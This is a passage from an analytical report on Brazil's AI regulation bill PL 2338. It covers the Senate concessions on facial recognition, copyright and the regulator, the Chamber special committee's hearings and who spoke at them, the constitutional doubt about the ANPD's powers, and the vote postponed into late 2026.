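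Digital rights groups also had reason to object to the rules on police cameras. Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira, a campaign to ban facial recognition in policing, was among the groups that wrote to Gomes alongside Coalizão Direitos na Rede in May. The 2023 bill had allowed live recognition in public places only under a separate federal law and with a judge's authorisation. Gomes's text writes the exceptions into the bill itself, including one for catching people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison, where the police need only inform the judge immediately. The text does require that any use be proportionate and that an official check the match. That check may prevent some wrongful arrests, but the cameras would still scan everyone who walks past.

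On 5 December Gomes nevertheless named CDR among the bodies that had supported his work and the published text. He did not say whether CDR also supported the cuts he had just announced.

### What industry failed to get

Several amendments sought tighter rules for classifying systems, but Gomes insisted that the list of high-risk uses stay open. He argued that a fixed list would soon be out of date and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were not on it. Industry did win a procedural safeguard that requires regulators to hear from the economic sectors concerned before adding a use.

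Gomes also refused to:

- limit the duties on general-purpose and generative AI to high-risk uses
- give business confederations three seats in the SIA, the new network of regulators
- delete the guidelines on protecting workers
- exempt AI used in companies' internal processes
- remove the whole chapter on the rights of people affected by AI.

The SIA brings sector regulators together under the coordination of the ANPD, which has no hierarchical authority over them. Most witnesses had recommended a similar arrangement to Mota Alves's panel in 2022. Some senators wanted to remove the ANPD's power over activities that have no regulator. Gomes kept that power because otherwise nobody would oversee those activities.

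Businesses were divided over copyright. Broadcasters and the cultural sector supported the protections for authors, and Senator Randolfe Rodrigues listed Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres among the artists backing the report. Marcos Rogério agreed that creators needed protection but thought it belonged in the copyright law. Gomes softened some of the wording in committee, then rejected all six floor amendments on copyright.

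### Mota Alves and the concessions

On 28 November Gomes thanked "Fabrício de Mota", evidently Mota Alves, among the jurists who had helped with the work. On 5 December he thanked a "Fabrício" without giving a surname. Neither remark shows what Mota Alves advised or whether he approved of the result. No interview or article giving his own view of these concessions has been found.

His 2023 speech doesn't settle the question either. He warned that vague provisions leave a dangerous margin for interpretation, and Marcos Rogério made much the same complaint about the wording on information integrity. But Mota Alves wanted a more robust and comprehensive law, while Marcos Rogério wanted that wording removed. The new "reasonable" period for explanations fits the speech badly, because it replaces a limit that any judge could apply with one that regulators still have to define.

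## The Chamber's special committee and the delayed vote

The Chamber of Deputies planned to finish its committee work on PL 2338 by the end of 2025. In June 2026 the rapporteur was still writing his report, and the vote was then delayed past the October elections. By early December no vote had been reported, and the deputies had less than three weeks left before their recess.

### The committee and its plan

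The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senate's log of Pacheco's bill. On 4 April Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ordered the creation of a special committee with 34 full members, as Congresso em Foco (2025) reported. The Chamber uses such a committee when more than four standing committees would otherwise have to give an opinion on a bill's substance.

The Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) lists 30 members and four vacancies. Six members came from the Liberal Party, the opposition party of Gomes and Marcos Rogério, and five from the alliance led by President Lula's Workers' Party, so neither side could approve a report without votes from the parties in between.

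Luísa Canziani became the committee's chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro its rapporteur. Canziani had been rapporteur for PL 21/2020, a much lighter AI bill, when it passed the Chamber. Ribeiro, who would propose the text, comes from Motta's home state of Paraíba. According to Congresso em Foco, special committees usually last for 40 plenary sessions and can be extended.

The committee met on 27 May to settle its work plan. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set out ten hearings from June to September, then a seminar in each of Brazil's five regions and an international seminar. Ribeiro's report was due by 25 November, and the committee would debate it and vote by the end of December.

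Some deputies' first concern was the effect on business. The first hearing request listed by Capital Digital (2025) is about competitiveness and innovation, and the second is about the difficulties companies would have in complying. The first request proposed inviting the CNI, the central bank, the OECD, the export promotion agency and an AI industry association, but no consumer group, trade union or digital rights organisation.

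### Who spoke at the hearings

Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) studied the committee's hearings for Data Privacy Brasil in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. They followed the sessions, summarised what each speaker said and, from July, checked their notes against the official minutes. They also sorted the speakers into four sectors, and the table gives each sector's share in rounded percentages.

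| Date in 2025 | Subject | Business | Government | Civil society | Academics and technical experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Concepts and models of regulation | 33 | 17 | 33 | 17 |
| 17 June | Concepts and models of regulation | 43 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| 8 July | Fundamental rights | 29 | 14 | 29 | 29 |
| 6 August | Governance | 29 | 57 | 14 | 0 |
| 12 August | Competitiveness | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
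| 19 August | Infrastructure and sandboxes | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 26 August | Infrastructure and sandboxes | 33 | 17 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 September | Generative AI and copyright | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 9 September | Generative AI and copyright | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 16 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | 13 | 50 | 13 | 25 |
| 30 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | 29 | 43 | 0 | 29 |
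| Average | | 33 | 28 | 22 | 18 |

The averages give every hearing equal weight, however many people spoke. The study gives an average of 15% for academics and technical experts, but its figures for the individual hearings average 17.6%. It also leaves out at least one session, an extraordinary public hearing on 10 September recorded in the Chamber's transcript.

Business had the largest share overall, though not a majority. Civil society had 22%, but its average falls to 13% without the two copyright hearings. The study did not examine whether groups that called themselves civil society were speaking for companies, so the share independent of business may be even smaller.

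The work plan called for balanced panels. It listed civil society and academics among the guests for the competitiveness hearing, but only business and government speakers took part. Civil society was also missing from both hearings on infrastructure, where people living near a proposed data centre might have spoken about its use of water and electricity.

Data Privacy Brasil has an interest in the outcome. Of its three directors, Bioni helped write the original bill and Zanatta testified to the jurists in 2022. The organisation sent the deputies its own proposals in September 2025, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). Rodrigues and colleagues say their study does not express the organisation's position. Even so, they assert without citing evidence that there is no sign of well-designed regulation harming innovation, a conclusion less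 useful than their record of who spoke.

### What the speakers disputed

The choice of regulator was still open. Some speakers feared that the ANPD, which coordinates oversight in the Senate text, would take on too much work and clash with other agencies, so they wanted a new body. Others preferred to use the ANPD and Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, because that would cost less and be legally safer.

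Copyright was one of the most heated issues. Publishers and the cultural sector wanted to keep the Senate's chapter on it and be paid when companies train AI on their work. Most technology companies said they could not license so much material in advance. They proposed letting copyright owners opt out electronically, with any payment either based on commercial use of the system's output or made through a collective scheme.

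One suggested method of opting out was robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner doesn't want automated programs to visit. This could work for a newspaper that runs its own site, but not for a songwriter whose lyrics appear on dozens of other people's sites, because she has no control over their files.

Speakers also disagreed about whether to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products, separately from those products. One compared the model to an engine and the product to a car. Unlike Filgueiras's screwdriver comparison in 2022, this supports having rules for both. The Senate's text already does this partly, by requiring documentation for some general-purpose systems.

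Some representatives of public bodies wanted lighter rules for small municipalities, which have fewer staff and less expertise than a federal agency. Another proposal would have treated AI in public services as high-risk only when it acts with a high degree of autonomy. Other experts and business representatives wanted the same rules for everyone. A small town may well need help to comply, but a resident wrongly refused a benefit there loses as much as a resident of São Paulo would.

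Business speakers revived ABES's 2023 proposal that following international standards should create a presumption of compliance. Health specialists wanted proof that a medical AI system works before anyone uses it on patients. Both proposals are specific enough to become amendments, and Gomes had found such proposals lacking at the start of the Senate hearings. The study's list of disputed points does not include recommendation algorithms, the subject of industry's main victory in the Senate.

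The study presents several ideas as new to Congress, including shared computing facilities for startups and small companies, because they do not appear in the 2022 report on which PL 2338 was based. But in October 2023 Maranhão had asked the Senate committee for public money for computing capacity, so at least that idea was not entirely new.

No known article or interview gives Mota Alves's view of the special committee or the delays, and the study withholds speakers' names, so it doesn't show whether he testified. During these months, in November 2025, he said the debate had to balance innovation and legal certainty, but he didn't recommend any change to the text in that remark. Two of the other jurists, Mendes and Bioni, had told the senators in 2023 that Brazil needed a central regulatory authority.

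### The power to create a regulator

The constitutional doubt that Mota Alves raised in 2022 comes from article 61, which allows only the president to propose new bodies of the federal executive. The Supreme Court has also held that a president's signature does not cure this kind of defect, so Lula's signature would not protect PL 2338.

The 2023 bill had largely avoided the problem by leaving the executive to choose the authority. The Senate brought it back by naming the ANPD and setting up the SIA, the network of regulators, in a bill that a senator had introduced. A company facing a fine could argue that the ANPD had no valid power to impose it. If a court agreed, the duties on companies might remain in force, but the ANPD would lack the authority to coordinate their enforcement.

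In December 2025 the government introduced a companion bill meant to fix the defect. If the president proposes the oversight arrangements, the objection about who proposed them no longer applies. But Congress must now coordinate two bills, and if PL 2338 became law first, the ANPD's powers would remain open to challenge until the companion bill passed.

The two bills also go through Congress in opposite order. PL 2338 started in the Senate, so the senators have the last word on it. Under article 64 of the constitution, a president's bill starts in the Chamber and the Senate reviews it, so the deputies would have the last word on the government's bill if it moved separately. Each house could then undo part of a scheme that the other had approved.

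### The missed vote of June 2026

The timetable was already slipping in November 2025. The committee held a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November, the day before Ribeiro's report was due (Carneiro and Fernandes, *Informação Técnica*). Canziani had said that the regional seminars would look at successful uses of AI in Brazil. These examples may have shown deputies what the technology can do, but they were unlikely to settle the arguments over copyright or the regulator.

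A vote seemed close in June 2026. Ribeiro had just argued for a "living law" on AI at a forum in Lisbon (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). On 7 June, *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the main subjects of the coming week in Congress.

Two days later Motta ruled out a vote that week. He said Ribeiro was still preparing the report (O Dia, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). The report was by then more than six months late. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate before going ahead (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026).

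Ribeiro did narrow the bill in one respect. On 17 June he asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill encouraging investment in data centres and ruled out putting the incentives in PL 2338, according to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. This kept an argument about subsidies out of an already contested bill.

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still promoting the subject during the campaign, and said in August that Brazil could not miss its opportunity in the new digital economy, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

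### The case for waiting and the case against it

Motta had a good procedural reason to consult the senators, who can't write a compromise of their own once the bill returns to them. If the deputies replaced payment for AI training with an opt-out, the Senate could reject the change and restore its own version. An agreement beforehand could keep the Senate from undoing months of the Chamber's work.

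There was also no finished report to vote on in June. Even in December 2024, when the Senate committee had just approved a text, senators asked for more time to read it. The delay gave Congress a chance to align the government's companion bill with PL 2338.

There were also real disagreements. At a debate in August 2026, specialists and government representatives were still asking for a law that would protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). This was almost a year after the Chamber's hearings on copyright, which suggests that the deputies needed to make a decision more than they needed to hear more speakers.

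Startupi argued that waiting was bad for companies, writing that they faced a regulatory vacuum while having to adapt to immediate and severe demands from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign. "Vacuum" goes too far, since consumer, civil and data protection law already apply to AI. The LGPD, for example, lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means.

The LGPD does not guarantee that a person will carry out the review of an automated decision. A job applicant rejected by software may get a second automated answer. The Senate text would let her ask for a human review and would require measures against bias in the system. Delay therefore hurts her more than it hurts a company that already has lawyers to tell it which laws apply.

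Other bills kept moving, and in June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on the rights of consumers who use AI. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported that it covers transparency, human review, data deletion and audits for discrimination. This narrower bill might help bank customers sooner, but job applicants and public servants would still need protection from another law.

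By 1 October, PL 2338 had 37 other proposals attached to it in the Chamber, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The deputies had done the opposite of what Bioni described to the senators in 2023, when he said the data protection law got past its deadlock once everyone agreed to work from a single text.

The election was a reasonable excuse for a few months of delay, but only until October. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting on pending bills and the budget. His announcement, as reported in Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara fará esforço concentrado nas três semanas que antecedem o recesso*, did not mention PL 2338. Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, reports that the Chamber approved an urgent procedure for 16 bills that day, including one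 on taxing data-centre services. The AI bill was not among the bills Grandi described.

The recess was due to start on 23 December, and the new deputies take office on 1 February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate carries over to the new legislature, but a special committee does not. Without a vote before then, Motta or his successor would need another way to get a report, probably through a new committee and perhaps with a new rapporteur. Any agreement with the Senate might also need renewing, because two-thirds of its seats were up for election in October.
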